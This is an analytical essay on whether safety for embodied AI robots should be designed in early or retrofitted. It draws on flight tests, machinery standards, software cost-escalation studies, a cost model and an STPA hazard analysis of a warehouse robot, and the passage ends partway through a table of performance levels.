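# Designing Safety into Embodied AI from the Start or Retrofitting It Later

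## The claim and what it means

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that acts on the physical world. A machine takes in sensor data, processes it with learned models, and moves something as a result. Self-driving cars and household robots both qualify, but a factory arm that repeats one programmed weld does not, because it uses no learned model. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, make much the same distinction and treat robotics as the wider field. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, call the label partly a marketing technique for setting recent systems apart from older robots. Still, the difference matters for safety, because nobody can yet predict what a large neural network will do by reading it line by line, as an engineer can with a welding program.

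A warehouse might use a wheeled robot with one arm to drive between the shelves and put items into boxes, in aisles it shares with human staff. Its cameras feed a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and an instruction such as "put the blue box on the cart" into movements. Language models write by predicting the next token, a small unit of text, and Perlo and colleagues explain that a VLA extends this method to control. The robot can hurt people directly, by driving into an ankle or dropping a crate. It can also endanger them without touching them, by putting a can of solvent down next to a heater.

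A robot's builders can design safety in by dealing with hazards before they settle the architecture, hardware and training plan. Or they can retrofit it by adding a safety mechanism after the architecture is settled, often when the robot is already at work. Many people in the field think designed-in safety is cheaper and scales better.

### Singletary's argument

In a short article for Electronic Design, *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (September 2025), Andrew Singletary argues that building safety in from the start is more efficient and scalable than adding it later. Singletary wrote a doctoral thesis on safety-critical control at Caltech and now runs the robotics software company 3Laws. He says young robotics companies build capabilities first and postpone safety because they need to show investors a working demonstration. This may bring in funding, but it also creates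 technical debt (shortcuts that must be fixed later), which becomes more expensive to clear as development goes on. He writes that retrofitting safety mechanisms into a system that wasn't designed for them is "exponentially more complex than building them in from the start", and harder still for a team without safety expertise.

Singletary gives no measurements, and "exponentially" probably just means "much". The mechanism is easy to believe, though. Suppose the builders of the warehouse robot decide after a year that it must stop whenever a person comes within reach of the arm. They need a sensor whose view the arm doesn't block, a circuit that can cut motor power without going through the main computer, and brakes to keep the arm from dropping its load when the power is cut. If the chassis has no room for the sensor and the joints have no brakes, the builders have to redesign the hardware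 for a change that seemed to need only new software.

The article then compares three ways to develop the autonomy software for a robot arm that works close to people:

- With no safety system, the team has to trust the autonomy software itself. It must test at length in a safe environment before it tests in the real one, which slows the first release and every update, and it can never anticipate every situation.
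- With a conventional safety system, an emergency stop halts the arm whenever something trips it. This takes pressure off the autonomy software, but each stop also ends the test, and because the safety system runs independently, the engineers learn little about what went wrong.
- With a dynamic safety layer, software checks each movement that the autonomy software proposes and corrects it as little as possible, using control barrier functions, a mathematical way of keeping a system inside safe limits. The arm keeps working, and the engineers get a record of what the autonomy software tried to do and why it was unsafe.

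Singletary prefers the dynamic layer. The complaint about emergency stops seems fair, but the one about diagnosis seems less so, since a team can log the arm's commands and sensor readings at the moment of a stop. A bigger problem is that the options differ in the kind of safety system the arm has, not in when the team installed it. A team could install a dynamic layer in its first month or its fourth year, so the comparison supports using the layer and only indirectly supports starting early.

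3Laws sells such a layer. Robotics 24/7's *MODEX 2026* describes the company's Supervisor for ROS (the Robot Operating System, a common software framework), which sits between a mobile robot's navigation software and its low-level controllers. A press release from Open Navigation and 3Laws lists one free version and two paid ones. In *Rethinking robotic safety* (2026), Amir Sharif, 3Laws's chief operating officer, argues that safety standards should move from fixed cages to boundaries updated in real time by software, a change that would presumably help the company's sales. Singletary may still be right, but the company's commercial interest is a reason to want independent evidence.

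### The aircraft

The article's only real deployment is on a military jet. In September 2024 the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 also called VISTA, with 3Laws' Guardrails software supervising the pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report fourteen test points over five flights. In every test, a human pilot deliberately tried to break through altitude limits, a g-force limit and a geofence (a boundary that the aircraft must not cross). As the aircraft neared an altitude limit or the geofence, the software blended more and more of a pre-planned safe manoeuvre into the pilot's commands. For g-force, it capped the command. The altitude and geofence limits held, but the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real actuators behave in a more complicated way than the software's simplified model.

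This is a strange example to cite for starting early, because the safety system was a retrofit that worked. The aircraft was originally an ordinary F-16D and first flew as VISTA in 1992, according to Casem in *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A*. Guardrails was added 32 years later, and Singletary and colleagues themselves call it an add-on safety module.

Part of the argument can still be defended. VISTA was built for testing unusual control software, and an upgrade programme under way in 2021 gave it a new system for autonomy tests. The guardrails plugged into that system, so the interface they needed already existed. A warehouse robot rushed from demonstration to product may well lack such an interface.

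### A stronger version

Five robotics researchers from four American universities and NVIDIA published a more demanding version of the claim in September 2026. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) say it is a common misconception that builders can leave safety until they have a capable robot. They see safety as a design problem at every stage. If the training data show only successful demonstrations, the model never encounters the dangerous outcomes. If the architecture has no memory, the robot can't take into account that someone loosened a lid ten minutes ago. Training, estimates of the model's own uncertainty, and guardrails at deployment also affect safety. The hardware "sets the ceiling" on what any software can do, so a robot with no sense of smell will serve spoiled milk.

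These authors treat guardrails like Singletary's as a final, complementary layer because of semantic safety, which depends on what objects and situations mean. For collision avoidance, engineers can mathematically define a set of unsafe physical states and keep the robot out of it. But nobody can write down every state in which a snack contains peanuts and the person reaching for it is allergic. In the warehouse, a layer that works with distances and speeds will keep the arm away from people but do nothing about the solvent next to the heater.

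This is a position paper, with no experiment that compares an early start with a late one. Sinha and colleagues note that much of the safety of large language models has come from post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has acquired its general abilities, and that robotics is heading the same way. The nearest precedent therefore involves a good deal of work on models that were already capable, which fits poorly with the paper's thesis. Sinha and colleagues would presumably reply that such work is harder with robots, because physical trials are expensive and dangerous and rarely produce the unusual events that matter most.

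### When and where

Both versions conflate two questions. The first is when the builders make a safety decision, before or after the design is fixed. The second is where the safety measure sits, whether in the robot's body, in the model, or in a separate layer that can overrule the model. The timing does not determine the location, though people tend to associate a separate layer with late decisions and safety inside the model with early ones.

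A team can plan a separate safety layer from the first day. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026), Gianpiero Negri of Amazon Robotics proposed a safety supervisor for AI-driven mobile robots whose design comes out of a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm. The supervisor was still in development in March 2026. NVIDIA offers a robot computer with safety hardware in the same module as the AI processor, so a team would normally choose that hardware when it chooses its computer. A team can also change the model late, by retraining it after testers or accidents expose a failure.

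Separate safety layers are often added late. The product in Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* puts a sensing zone around an industrial robot already on the factory floor, and slows or stops the robot as people approach. The most impressive case is again the F-16, whose Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a software update that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

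How hard that retrofit was depended on the type of flight control computer chosen for the jet long before. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the laboratory concentrated on jets that computers already controlled, where engineers could add software to the flight control computer. Some older F-16s had analog computers, so researchers first had to develop a hybrid computer that accepts digital cards, which could bring the system to more than 400 National Guard aircraft (Woodard (2013), in *Collision Avoidance Technology Expands to F-16 Aircraft*).

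| Where safety sits | Early decision | Late decision |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Soft materials and touch sensors in the first design, as Sinha and colleagues suggest | Digital cards for analog F-16 computers (Woodard) |
| Model | Training data that include failures and dangerous events | Retraining after a failure comes to light |
| Separate layer | Amazon Robotics' proposed supervisor (Negri) | Guardrails on the X-62A; Auto GCAS on the F-16 |

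The rows are connected. The digital cards, for example, change the body in a way that makes a separate layer possible. Feng and colleagues divide a robot into four layers, from the sensors and motors up to the cloud, and observe that failures rarely stay in the layer where they start.

### The order of risk reduction

Machinery engineers had a settled view of where safety belongs in the design process long before VLAs existed. ISO's general standard *Safety of machinery* (2010), known as ISO 12100, defines three kinds of protective measure, which designers work through in order.

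They start with inherently safe design, which means removing a hazard or reducing its risk by changing the machine itself, without guards or protective devices. For the warehouse robot, this could be a lighter arm or motors too weak to crush a hand. They then use safeguarding for hazards that the design can't reasonably remove. For example, a scanner could stop the wheels when someone steps into the aisle. Last, they provide information for use, which means markings, warnings and instructions that tell staff about the residual risk, the risk that remains after the first two steps.

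This order is law in the European Union. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards or minimise risks by design, then take protective measures, then inform users of the remaining risks, "in the order given". It applies from 20 January 2027 (Intertek, 2025). ISO 12100 is also under revision, and the public comment period on the latest draft ended on 14 September 2026 (DIN, *Safety of machinery*, 2026).

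By this classification, a dynamic safety layer is in the same category as guards, however sophisticated it is. A team that adds one before asking whether the arm needs to be so heavy has skipped a step. The VLA is harder to classify. The standard counts a change to a machine's "operating characteristics" as inherently safe design, and training a model to move slowly near people is arguably such a change. But engineers can't calculate what a VLA will do in a scene it has never encountered the way they can calculate how hard a light, slow arm will hit someone.

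The order ranks measures but does not set a timetable for them. In practice, ranking and timing are hard to separate, because design options are the first to become unavailable. The Regulation also requires a risk assessment whose results shape the design, so for machinery on the European market it already partly settles when safety work must happen, regardless of the economics. It also allows for later corrections by requiring that, where a machine's behaviour evolves by itself, the manufacturer design the control system so that people can correct the machine at all times.

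### Showing that it is safe

At some point the builders have to convince someone else, perhaps a customer or a regulator, that their system is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the warehouse robot, the top-level claim might be that it will not seriously injure trained staff in this building at walking speed. Narrower claims support that one (the brakes hold, the scanner detects a crouching person), each with its own test results. The argument covers only the stated use, so it no longer applies if the same robot moves to a hospital ward.

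For robots that do many different tasks, Sinha and colleagues expect the safety case to depend heavily on evaluation. Because real-world testing puts people at risk, much of that evaluation has to happen offline, in simulations and question-and-answer benchmarks, and someone then has to show that the results hold in the real world. Mathematical guarantees don't remove the need to show this. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on their chosen model of the aircraft, and the small g-force violations show what happens when the two differ.

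### Four claims in one

"More efficient and scalable" covers at least four claims, and there is no reason to expect the same verdict on all of them.

The cost claim is that dealing with a given hazard costs less before a team settles the design than after. A test would compare the cost of the same fix at different stages of a project. A fair comparison also has to count the money spent on early safety work for prototypes that never reach a customer, which the team could have saved by waiting.

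The effectiveness claim is that a robot with designed-in safety injures fewer people than the same robot with a retrofit. The strongest version, that safety added late doesn't work, is ruled out by Auto GCAS, a retrofit that does work. A weaker version still stands, that some hazards have no good late remedy because the robot's body lacks the necessary sensor or brake.

Singletary also writes that innovation moves faster when safety comes first, and calls this "paradoxical but proven". The flight tests offer some support. In the altitude test, the pilot always kept partial control, but the aircraft bobbed up and down near the limits, and the software stepped in earlier than it needed to above the altitude floor. In Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force*, the Test Pilot School's commandant, Col. James Valpiani, says the X-62's boundaries let engineers test very immature software without really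 endangering the crew. This supports the idea that firm limits make bold experiments possible. But the X-62 got its autonomy system decades after it was built, so the benefit seems to come from having the limits rather than from having them early.

Scalability could mean more robots or more kinds of task, and the answer may differ between the two. Once a software layer works on one warehouse robot, copying it to a thousand identical ones takes little extra work, whether the team designed it in from the start or added it later. Extending it to new tasks is harder. Sinha and colleagues warn that the guardrails for a generalist robot may need an understanding of safety as broad as the robot's range of tasks. For example, a rule that keeps the robot a minimum distance from people works while it carries boxes, but not when it has to hand someone a knife.

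## What late safety fixes cost

Engineers have argued about the cost of late changes for about fifty years. Almost all their figures come from software and aerospace projects rather than robots, and they cover all errors, not just safety errors. The figures can't be used to test Singletary's claim directly, but they give some idea of whether it is reasonable to say that costs grow "exponentially".

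Taken literally, exponential growth means that the cost of a fix multiplies by roughly the same factor at each phase, as in 1, 4, 16, 64. A cost can also rise a lot in a straight line, as in 1, 8, 15, 22, in which case a company pays the same extra amount for each phase it delays the fix.

### NASA's estimates

*Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimates the cost of correcting an error in a system's requirements, the statements of what the system must do. The estimates are for a project that combines hardware and software, on the scale of a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. If a correction costs 1 unit during the requirements phase, the same correction is estimated to cost 3–8 units in the design phase, 7–16 in the build phase, 21–78 during integration and test, and 29 to more than 1,500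 once the system is in operation.

The last range is so wide because the NASA team used three methods on three kinds of project and got very different answers. For the bottom-up method, they took a finished spacecraft project, worked out how much each phase had cost, and calculated from this what a correction would cost in each phase. For the total cost breakdown, they examined the hardware errors in a twenty-year aircraft project and what it cost to fix them. The top-down method used a hypothetical communications satellite, which they modelled on a computer from cost estimates. iSYSTEM's *How much do embedded systems development errors actually cost?*, an article from a company that sells tools to embedded-software developers, gives the results side by side:

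| Phase of the correction | Spacecraft (bottom-up) | Aircraft hardware (cost breakdown) | Satellite (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 8 | 3–4 | 4 |
| Build | 16 | 13–16 | 7 |
| Integration and test | 21 | 61–78 | 28 |
| Operation | 29 | 157–186 | 1,615 |

Only the aircraft costs come close to growing exponentially. They multiply by three to five at each step until testing, and by about two and a half after that. The spacecraft costs rise almost linearly, by 5 to 8 units per phase. The satellite costs rise fairly gently until launch, then jump by a factor of almost 58 because nobody normally repairs a satellite in orbit. That jump has more to do with access than with lateness, so a similar one is less likely for a warehouse robot, which a technician can easily reach.

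The aircraft column is also the only one based on errors that engineers actually made and paid to fix. The spacecraft figures were calculated from phase budgets, and the satellite was hypothetical.

The cost ratio also depends heavily on which phase is used as the baseline. Some of the decisions behind designed-in safety are made during the design phase rather than the requirements phase. For the spacecraft, a correction in operation costs under 4 times as much as one in the design phase, compared with 29 times as much as one in the requirements phase. For the aircraft, a correction in operation still costs about 50 times as much as one in the design phase.

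### Where the curve comes from

The idea that later fixes cost more is much older than the NASA paper. Barry Boehm, a software engineer, first reported rising correction costs in 1976. The best-known version is a chart in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, with data on large systems from IBM, the telephone companies GTE and Bell Labs, and the aerospace contractor TRW. On this chart, the cost of a fix in a large project rises about 100-fold before the customer receives the software. In Boehm's data for small projects, the cost rose less steeply.

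Boehm later qualified the claim, though people who quote the curve tend to leave this out. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) still put it first, but they wrote that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive and explained that they had added "often" deliberately. They thought the ratio was more like 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) searched the literature for evidence that late fixes cost more and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or to related work by Boehm. They identified nine sources with data from real projects, including the four behind the 1981 chart, but could no longer get most of the data. Some of the original papers don't make clear whether "cost" means hours of work or money. At a workshop, engineers from Toshiba and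 IBM had reported ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects, also without data that anyone could check. Other reports did not show such large increases. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, fixing certain non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

Menzies and colleagues are especially critical of a table in the NASA paper that lists nine earlier "studies" of error costs. They say that only Boehm's book contains real project data, and that four of the other entries are fictitious examples, one is a pen-and-paper exercise, and one gives no source. This criticism weakens the NASA paper's literature review more than its own three estimates, which used other inputs. Menzies and colleagues still include the NASA paper among their own nine sources with real data.

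Hardware designers have a similar rule, that a chip bug costs ten times more to fix at each successive stage. In *The Cost of SoC Bugs*, Albin, who worked on chip design at Oracle, could find no public studies behind the rule and traced its references to the same chart from the punch-card era.

Organisations use these numbers to make spending decisions. The essay *Rocket science and big money* criticises NASA for claiming an 83-to-1 return on independent checks of its software, a figure based on fixes in the field costing about 200 times as much as fixes at the requirements stage. If they actually cost closer to 5 times as much, the return is far lower, though the checks may still be worthwhile.

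The curve could still be right despite its weak sourcing. Albin concedes that the trend looks somewhat like what happens on real projects, and a change that affects more finished work should usually cost more, though how much more is in doubt.

### The 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the idea, which they call the delayed issue effect, on new data. They define the delay as the gap between the phase in which developers introduce an issue and the phase in which they resolve it. Resolving the issue must also become "very much" harder, meaning that a later phase takes more effort than all earlier phases combined. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 qualifies, but NASA's spacecraft figures don't, because 21 is less than 1 + 8 + 16. A cost could therefore rise 29-fold and still not meet the definition. In their statistical test, the researchers used a looser standard and looked for any clear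 difference in fixing times between phases.

The data came from 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014, in areas such as banking, aviation and medical devices. Developers logged their working time in minutes and recorded where each defect arose and where they removed it. The table gives the median minutes per defect. A unit test checks one piece of a program, an integration test checks the pieces together, and a system test checks the whole.

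| Defect introduced during | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

The only difference in the study that passed the statistical tests was for defects from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes to resolve in a requirements review and 24 minutes in a unit test. The slowest fixes were not dramatically different either. At the 90th percentile, a requirements defect took 42 minutes in the first review and 126 minutes in system testing.

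If anything, the method should have exaggerated how long late fixes take. Menzies and colleagues divided all the time developers spent on a review or test by the number of defects they removed there, so a long test that finds two defects makes each seem very slow to fix, even if the repairs were trivial. Albin relays a warning about this mistake from the software economist Capers Jones. The late figures are still low, which makes the result more convincing.

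However, the fix times vary widely. For requirements defects that developers fixed during system testing, the median was 24 minutes, and the middle half of the times spanned 108 minutes. Variation this large could easily hide a doubling in fix time, but it could hardly hide a 100-fold increase.

A more serious limit is that every project used the Team Software Process, a method meant to catch defects early by having developers review their own work and then each other's. The institute that developed it employed two of the paper's four authors. None of the four claims that the result holds for projects run in other ways. Most of the projects were also small, with a median of six people and about two months of work. Roughly a quarter of the fixes only changed documentation.

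The data also stop at delivery, when a retrofit typically begins. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older sources reported 40-fold or 100-fold increases before delivery, and that their own data show no such increases. This is a fair answer to Boehm's chart, but it is less useful for estimating the cost of changing a thousand robots in the field.

In *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, Derek Jones (2021), who writes about evidence in software engineering, plotted about 7,000 defects from one safety-critical software project. Fixing time rose with the number of phases between a mistake and its discovery, but the growth slowed with distance rather than being exponential. Fixing time rose roughly with the square root of the number of phases, so a mistake found four phases later took about twice as long to fix as one found one phase later.

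Jones also notes that finding mistakes early costs money, a point that advocates of early work tend to skip. People who won't read a requirements document carefully may be willing to try a running program, and some mistakes only appear when the parts have to work together. In a warehouse, a week with a prototype might well teach the team more about where people physically stand than a month of meetings.

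### What makes a late change expensive

One project that Menzies and colleagues cite is CCPDS-R, a safety-critical missile defence system with about a million lines of code, which Walker Royce described in a book on software management. Changes to the design, including the architecture, took about twice as much effort as changes during implementation and testing, and the cost of fixes in those later phases rose only slowly. Boehm attributes this to the developers' focus on removing architectural risk early. Boehm and Basili add that good architecture keeps most fixes inside small, self-contained modules.

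Both sides can cite this case. It supports early work, but only of a narrow kind. The team had to get the structure right at the start so that later errors would be cheap to fix, but it didn't have to find every error then. The guardrails on the X-62A benefited from something similar, since the jet already had a system they could connect to.

Late fixes become expensive when one change forces many others. In NASA's satellite model, errors that affected neighbouring subsystems were far more expensive than errors confined to one. Albin explains that chip engineers have to detect a bug, isolate it, fix it, retest, and put the fix back into the design. The further downstream the bug gets, the harder it is to isolate, and the greater the number of teams that have to accept a new version and repeat their own work. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge that an early mistake in the basic architecture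 of something like an aircraft carrier may be too expensive to change, even if the software for its lifts and radar displays is easy to revise.

The kind of change being made probably explains much of the disagreement. The cost of a fix stays flat over time for a few thousand lines of code that a small team can edit and retest in an afternoon. It rises more steeply when someone has to make new parts, repeat certification tests on a machine that had already passed them, or visit every unit that customers have bought.

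A late hardware fix becomes relatively more expensive as the fleet grows, as some invented figures show. Suppose that designing brakes for the warehouse robot's arm costs $100,000 whenever the team does it. Fitting them costs $300 per robot in the factory, or $1,500 if a technician does it later. For ten robots, early brakes cost $103,000 and late ones $115,000, a small difference. For a thousand robots, the totals are $400,000 and $1.6 million. The ratio of late to early cost rises from 1.1 to 4, but it stays below 5, the ratio between the two fitting costs, however large the fleet gets. If the team must also redesign the joint to make room for the brakes, or repeat its certification tests, the ratio will be higher even for a small fleet. A software fix costs almost nothing per robot, so fleet size barely affects its total cost.

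The VLA doesn't fit neatly into either group. A company can send a retrained model to its whole fleet as cheaply as any other software. But a neural network is far from a set of self-contained modules, so teaching it to keep solvents away from heaters may also change how it handles boxes. The team may then have to repeat tests that the robot had already passed. Nobody seems to have measured how this affects the cost of late fixes.

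These ratios may also overstate the cost of deferred safety work, because they concern errors, and part of the cost of a late error is finding it. A team that decides in March to add a scanner next year already knows what is missing. If it leaves a mounting point and a spare connector, the late work should cost much less than an estimate based on NASA's figures. But a team that leaves no room for the scanner is not much better off than one that forgot it.

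### What the design commits

Product designers have a related rule of thumb that design decisions determine about 80% of a product's manufacturing cost. Once a team has chosen a steel arm with six motors, it has more or less committed itself to the cost of the steel and motors, although it may not pay for them for another year.

The closest available data for robots comes from a large aerospace company that developed two drones over seven years. The drones had 211 system-level requirements in total, and the engineers recorded 58 cases in which the design failed to meet one. In 32 of these cases, the mistake dated from before the company had settled on a concept. But the engineers caught only 8 of the 58 that early. They found 19 during testing, mostly in the final flight tests, and 24 in service.

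A concept-stage mistake that survived until system testing led to about 13 times as much rework, counted in activities engineers had to repeat. Work done before the company froze the design accounted for 86% of the expected cost of work and rework, including 34% from before it froze the concept. This is reasonably close to the 80% rule, but the figures come from only one company and are based on activities rather than invoices.

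Concept-stage mistakes discovered in service led to less rework than those found in testing because the company usually didn't fix them. Instead, it revised the requirement, accepted that the aircraft fell short, and changed how people operated it. This may be a sensible compromise for flying range. But if a company treats a safety requirement this way, the late fix can look cheap in its accounts because nobody made it, while the people near the machine bear the risk.

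Deciding everything at the start is also risky, because early decisions have the most influence and engineers make them when they know least. In the drone figures, an activity before the concept freeze had a 59% chance of giving rise to a missed requirement, much higher than in later stages, although the sample was small and the margin of error wide.

Data on road vehicles is scarcer. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* (Langenfeld, Post and Podelski, 2016) analyses the requirements defects in a five-year automotive project at Bosch, including the number of each kind and their cost. Such an analysis can help a company decide which mistakes to look for in its next project. But it covers a single project, so it can't show what would have happened if the team had done its safety work earlier or later.

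None of this research compares projects with similar machines and hazards where one team dealt with safety early and the other late. For robots, there seems to be no such comparison at all, which isn't very surprising, since no company will build the same robot twice just to compare the costs. Any single multiplier for the cost of retrofitting safety to a robot is therefore a guess.

### When early work pays

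Even with a reliable multiplier, whether early work is cheaper depends on the chance that the robot is deployed, because many robots never reach a customer. Suppose that dealing with a hazard early costs 1 unit, dealing with it after deployment costs *m* units, and the robot reaches deployment with probability *p*. Early work always costs 1, while waiting costs *p* × *m* on average because the team pays *m* only if the robot is deployed. Early work is therefore cheaper on average when *p* is greater than 1/*m*.

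If a late fix costs twice as much as an early one, fixing the problem early saves money on average when the robot has a better than 50% chance of deployment. If a late fix costs 29 times as much, as in NASA's spacecraft estimate, the threshold falls to about 3.4%. Measured from the design phase, NASA's multiple is about 3.6, which raises the threshold to 28%. These figures are only illustrative, because they concern requirements errors on aerospace projects and a robotics company's own multiple may differ.

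The unit cost of early work should count everything the work requires, including time. The iSYSTEM article describes how a late launch can shorten a product's time on sale and send customers to competitors. It attributes the delay to errors that engineers find late, but three months of hazard analysis before the first demonstration could also delay a launch.

Boehm and Basili estimate from data on 161 projects that highly dependable software costs about 50% more per instruction to develop. But it then costs about 15% less per instruction to maintain than to develop, while undependable software costs about 50% more. If maintenance makes up 70% of the usual lifetime cost, the two cost about the same overall. A project cancelled before release never recovers the extra development cost, which is the best financial argument for waiting to add safety.

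But this leaves out how the defects affect the software's users. When Boehm and Basili include the cost of failures in operation, the undependable version of their example, a commercial billing system, costs about three times as much to own as the highly dependable version. Defects in a robot arm can also cause physical injuries, such as a broken wrist, in addition to financial losses like those from billing errors.

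To account for that, let *H* be the expected harm that early work would have prevented between deployment and the late fix, in the same units. The average cost of waiting is then *p* × (*m* + *H*), so the threshold falls to 1/(*m* + *H*).

Early work can also be wasted if the team changes the arm or the task and has to redo the safety work. If this happens with probability *r* and the second attempt costs as much as the first, early work costs 1 + *r* on average, and the threshold rises to (1 + *r*)/(*m* + *H*). The table uses *H* = 3, which is arbitrary, and *r* = 0.6, which is roughly the drone company's rate of early mistakes and probably too high for a team with a stable design.

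| Early work is cheaper if the chance of deployment exceeds | Late fix costs 2 | Late fix costs 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fix only | 50% | 3.4% |
| With harm before the fix | 20% | 3.1% |
| With a chance of redoing early work | 80% | 5.5% |
| With both | 32% | 5.0% |

When a late fix is very expensive, the other terms hardly change the answer, and almost any serious product should have safety work done early. The other terms decide the answer if a late fix costs only twice as much as early work. For example, a start-up that expects to rebuild its robot three times before selling one has an *r* of 3 rather than 0.6. If a late fix is cheap and waiting causes no harm, the start-up would be right to wait even if it were certain to reach the market.

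The team may also discover after deployment that the early measure missed the real hazard. It then pays for the early work, the harm and the late fix, and the threshold becomes 1/((1 − *r*)(*m* + *H*)). With *r* = 0.6, *m* = 2 and harm left out, the threshold is 125%, so early work wouldn't be worthwhile even if deployment were certain. With *H* = 3, the threshold drops to 50%.

A lot therefore depends on *H*, which is the hardest number to estimate. Albin lists liability for safety defects and damage to a company's reputation among the costs of a bug, and says they can be much larger than the engineering costs. Even these include only the harm that reaches the company. An injury can harm a worker badly but cost the company little if the worker never sues. A company that counts only its own losses will set *H* too low and wait too often.

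## Setting safety requirements before the design is fixed

A company can't estimate *H*, the harm that early work would prevent, until it knows how the robot might hurt people. Engineers find this out through a hazard analysis and turn the results into testable requirements. The analysis depends more on people who know the building and the job than on a prototype, so a team can do most of this work before ordering any motors.

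Under the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), the manufacturer determines the limits of the machine, identifies the hazards, estimates the risks, decides which ones need reducing, and reduces them. The manufacturer then repeats the process, because a guard or a brake can create new hazards.

### Where the robot will work

The operating domain is the set of places, people, tasks and conditions for which the robot is meant to be safe. A first draft for the warehouse robot might cover one building with dry, level concrete floors, aisles at least 2.4 m wide, normal indoor lighting and trained staff. The robot would carry closed boxes of up to 10 kg at no more than 1.0 m/s. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) uses a similar example, a mobile robot validated for a mapped warehouse aisle but not for loading docks or construction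 sites.

Most of these limits affect a number that the team will need later. Wet concrete, for instance, gives the tyres less grip, so the robot takes longer to stop. Each exclusion makes the safety work easier but loses the company some customers. It also has to be enforced, since a manual that specifies dry floors won't keep the robot off wet ones. The team can either give the robot a way to detect wet floors or plan the braking for them.

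The Regulation also requires the manufacturer to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use that is not intended in the instructions but results from predictable human behaviour. People in a warehouse will hang jackets over the sensors, ride on the base, and duck under the arm to grab a box. Order pickers can probably identify other examples faster than the engineers can.

If a machine's behaviour evolves by itself, its control system must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This requirement is awkward to apply to a robot that runs on a general-purpose VLA. Engineers can enforce the movement space with a map, but the task is harder to define because the robot's main selling point is that it will follow almost any instruction.

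### What can go wrong

The next step is to list the harms and work backwards to their causes. Besides hitting an ankle, dropping a crate or leaving solvent by a heater, the warehouse robot could trap a hand against a shelf or tip over. Some hazards arise outside the main task and are easy to forget, such as the Regulation's example of a machine hitting a person while driving itself to its charging station.

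A traditional way to find causes is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers ask how each component could fail and what would happen next. For example, a scanner might stop detecting objects, a brake might wear out or a cable might break. FMEA is necessary, but it starts from component failures. Exponent points out that a physical AI system can also cause harm while working as intended, because its abilities fall short in some situation. Carmakers have a separate standard for this problem, ISO 21448. Exponent adds that learned models bring further risks, such as biased data and unpredictable behaviour.

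### One pass of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT and her colleagues, looks for causes in the way a system is controlled. Feng and colleagues place it in the older functional-safety tradition, which they associate mainly with hardware and middleware. But the method works on any controller that gives commands and receives feedback, including a person or a neural network. One pass for the warehouse robot could go like this:

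1. The analysts name the loss and the hazard. The loss is an injury to a worker. The hazard is that the robot moves when a person is too close for it to stop in time.
2. They draw the control structure. A dispatcher gives the VLA a task, the VLA sends commands to the wheels and arm, and the cameras and a laser scanner send data back.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. For each command, they ask what happens if the controller doesn't give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it too early or too late, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. One answer is that the VLA commands the base to drive forward after a stop, while a worker is still in the aisle.
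4. They ask why the controller would do that. Suppose the robot stopped for a worker, who then crouched to pick up a label. The arm is holding a large box in front of the scanner, so the worker disappears from the data. In training, an aisle with nobody visible was always clear, so the VLA sets off.

The analysts then require that, after stopping for a person, the robot stay still until its sensors have an unobstructed view of the aisle for at least 2 m ahead and detect nobody, or until a worker confirms that the aisle is clear. A tester can check this with a dummy crouching behind a box.

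No component fails in this scenario. The scanner measures correctly, the motors follow their commands, and the VLA does what it learned to do. A thorough FMEA might list a blocked scanner, but none of its steps would reveal the VLA's mistake, which is to assume that no one is there when it can't see anyone. The requirement also affects the hardware, because the team now has to move the scanner, add a second one, or change how the arm carries boxes. Any of these changes takes an afternoon while the design is still a drawing.

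STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is, so it can't replace the analysis of component failures. It also finds only the scenarios analysts think to ask about, which is a serious limit with a VLA. A welding robot has a short list of commands, but a single VLA command such as "put the object down" can involve any object and any surface in the building.

For the solvent, the unsafe control action is that the VLA releases a container of flammable liquid near a source of heat. A requirement to recognise flammable liquids would depend on the model's judgement, which is in doubt. The team may do better to mark the heaters on the robot's map and forbid the robot to put anything down within 2 m of them, because an ordinary program can check that rule. The rule would not cover a portable heater brought in later and missing from the map.

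### Rating the risks

When a control system has to provide protection, the team must decide how reliable that protection needs to be. In machinery, the usual method comes from the standard ISO 13849-1. For each hazard, the team judges whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed rarely or often, and whether they can usually get out of the way. These judgments determine the required performance level, from a to e, for the safety function, which is the specific protective job that the control system does. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

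| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At worst, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
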